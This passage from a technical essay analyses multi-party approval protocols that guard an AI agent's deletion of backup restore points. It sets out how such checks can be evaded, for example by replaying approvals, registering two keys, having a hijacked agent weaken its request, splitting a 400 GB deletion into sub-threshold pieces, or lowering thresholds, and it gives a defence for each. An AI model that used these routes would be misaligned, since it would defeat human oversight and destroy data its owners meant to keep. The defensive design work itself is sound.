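Passing these checks does not authorise the action. The checks do not cover the agents' verdicts or the law, so a set of approvals can pass while the security agent's veto still stands. Under a two-of-three policy, the approvals can also pass after the third person has refused, because the checks do not test for refusals. The refusal stays on record as signed evidence, and whoever relies on the approvals must decide how much weight to give it.

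The same approvals would also pass every time someone presented them, so the storage system has to keep track of which ones it has used. The times come from the approvals themselves, so someone could backdate an approval. If the list of people and keys is wrong, approvals from the wrong people can pass every check.

EP-QUORUM has had little outside testing. Its three reference programs give the same results on a shared set of test cases, but one team wrote all three programs, and Schrock does not count their agreement as independent evidence.

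### Signed defaults in Countersign

*counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) proposes a similar protocol that treats silence differently. The agent signs a request, called an Intent, that names the action, the permitted approvers, the number of approvals required, a time limit and a default outcome. If time runs out, the default applies and the coordinating service signs a receipt for it. In one example, an agent asks to release a payment to a vendor, with a ten-minute limit and a default of "reject". Nobody answers in time, so the payment is rejected, and the record shows that the lack of an answer was the reason.

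When a request needs more than one approver, the default cannot be "approve", and any single rejection is final. Each approver therefore has a veto, whereas EP-QUORUM lets the relying party decide what effect a refusal has.

Kumaresan argues that a dishonest coordinating service can at most withhold or delay a request, which "fails closed to the signed Default". Withholding a request fails closed only if the default is to reject. With a single approver, the default can be "approve", and the service can then get the action approved by not delivering the request.

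The agent signs the Intent, so a hijacked agent could weaken the Intent's settings. SW4RM's proposal messages carry the same risk. The draft's procedure for resolving an Intent does not compare these settings with the organisation's own policy, so the organisation has to add that check.

### When the action changes or someone reuses an approval

The action hash stops the database agent from using an approval for one directory to delete another, but it covers only what is in the request. If the request names only a directory, restore points added there after the owner approves don't change the hash, so the approval still covers deleting them. The request should therefore include a hash of the file list, which the storage system recomputes just before deleting.

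A hash also can't show what the owner saw on the screen. Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the protocol, because an approver could sign for one action while looking at a description of another. The approval software must build its display from the same data it hashes. For high-value actions, a second, independently controlled channel must also show the main details.

To prevent an approval from being reused, each request needs a random identifier that works only once. The storage system must look up the identifier and mark it as used in a single step, or two copies arriving together could both pass. This protects only systems that share the same list of used identifiers, so an approval should also name the system it is for. Otherwise, someone could reuse it on a storage system with a separate list.

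An approval can also be reused in a later attempt. Suppose the deputy approved a deletion yesterday, but the request failed because nobody else did. Today the deputy has doubts and the head of operations approves. Someone could combine yesterday's approval with today's to get two approvals. To prevent this, Schrock has the relying party, or a service it trusts, issue an identifier for each attempt, which every approver signs.

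Some systems allow an approval to be used more than once. In McGuinness's profile, an approval can cover similar requests until it expires, so people don't have to answer the same question repeatedly. In one example, permission to read a document lasts four hours. Reuse is convenient for reading, but an approval to delete something should work only once.

### One person with two keys

EP-QUORUM compares keys as well as names, so it detects when the deputy registers one security key under two names. But if the deputy registers a different key under each name, every check passes, and one person can satisfy a two-person rule.

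The remedy is to control who gets onto the list. Kumaresan requires an organisation key, separate from the coordinating service's key, to confirm every registration. Schrock recommends that a second party confirm each registration, because a service that controls the list alone could register its own key under a real employee's name. Either way, somebody has to check each new approver against the company's staff records.

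Separate keys don't make AI reviewers' mistakes independent either, so the list should also record each agent's model, version and operator.

### Splitting a large action

Suppose deletions of less than 10 GB need no approval, and the directory holds 400 GB. The database agent could delete it in 41 pieces of just under 10 GB each, and every piece would comply with the policy. An agent could do this without intending to evade the rule, because smaller deletions succeed and larger ones don't.

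The check keeps a running total of unapproved deletions, which the company could limit to 10 GB per day for the whole volume. If the limit applied to each agent separately, 41 agents could split the work and delete 410 GB a day without approval. The storage system also has to reserve part of the limit for each request before it deletes anything. Otherwise, if two 6 GB requests arrived together while the total was zero, the system could allow both and delete 12 GB.

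A daily total only slows the deletion, since an agent could still remove the whole directory in 40 days. Size is also a poor measure of harm, because the one file that makes a restore possible may be tiny. Any deletion of a restore point should therefore need approval, whatever its size.

### Two organisations with different rules

Suppose the company requires the owner's approval, and the storage provider requires approval from two people and a 48-hour delay. Reece (2026) notes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing authorisation systems assume a single trust domain, meaning one set of identities and rules. This example has two, and neither organisation can safely treat the other's approval as its own.

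The simplest solution is for each organisation to apply its own rule and for the deletion to go ahead only if both rules are satisfied. The provider can ask for the company's approval at the moment of deletion. In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a service responds to a sensitive request with a challenge. The agent takes the challenge to an authorisation server, which obtains the approval and issues a token describing the approved operation. The provider does not need to know how the company's panel voted, but it must trust the authorisation server.

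Requiring both approvals blocks more safe actions. If each organisation wrongly rejects 8.1% of safe requests, independently of the other, the requirement will block 15.5% of them. The two organisations can also deadlock, for example if a customer has a legal right to have data erased and the provider's rule blocks the deletion. Their contract should specify who settles such a conflict and by when.

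### Changing the rule

A decision rule protects the backups no better than the procedure for changing it does. If two engineers can lower the threshold from four approvals to one and remove the other conditions, two engineers and one agent can delete the restore points. The requirements for weakening a rule should therefore be stricter than the rule. If agents could vote to remove the requirement for the owner's approval, the policy would no longer have a human-required rule.

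A change can weaken a rule without seeming to. For example, adding a sixth reviewer while keeping the threshold at four lets any four of the six approve. With the error rates used earlier and independent mistakes, this raises false approvals from 0.67% to 1.7%. A program can detect this by running the old and new rules on every set of verdicts. If any set passes under the new rule but not the old one, the change weakens the rule. This check misses changes in the reviewers themselves, so replacing the model behind a reviewer should also count as a rule change.

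Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, suggests treating the two directions differently. In this design, one failed check immediately raises the level of oversight an agent needs, while lowering it takes a sustained run of successes. Zagarella also warns that an attacker who can lower the requirement never triggers a refusal, so organisations should watch for a gradual decline. The same asymmetry suits changes that people make. One possible arrangement for the backup volume is:

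| Change | Who must agree | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold or add a veto over deletions | The owner or the head of security | Immediately |
| Lower the threshold, remove a veto, or add a reviewer | The owner and the head of security | After 48 hours |
| Add an approver or replace a key | The same two people, after an identity check | After 48 hours |
| Change this table | The same two people and a senior manager | After a week |
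| Let deputies act for an absent owner | Two people named in advance | Immediately, for four hours |

The delay gives others time to notice a change made by an attacker or a careless colleague. Without the second-to-last row, someone could weaken the procedure first and then the rule. No agent appears in the table, and the database agent should not be able to edit the policy file.

If software adjusts reviewers' weights automatically, people can approve a range for each weight in advance. Any adjustment outside that range should go through the full procedure. The program that compares rules can check that no combination of weights within these ranges removes a veto.

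A change also affects requests that are still waiting. Schrock ties approvals to a policy version, so a new version cancels any approvals the executor has not yet used.

An emergency change to a rule needs an end time in the policy, so that the old rule returns even if everyone forgets to restore it. For emergency access, McGuinness recommends a written justification, the shortest practical duration, notice to the owner or security staff, and a review afterwards. The same conditions suit emergency rule changes, and the people who make a change should not be able to renew it on their own.

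When the deputies' temporary authority expires, the original rule applies again, but any data they deleted is still gone. If the disk is filling up while the owner is on a plane, the deputies should be allowed to use their four hours to enlarge the volume or move the directory to other storage, but not to delete it.
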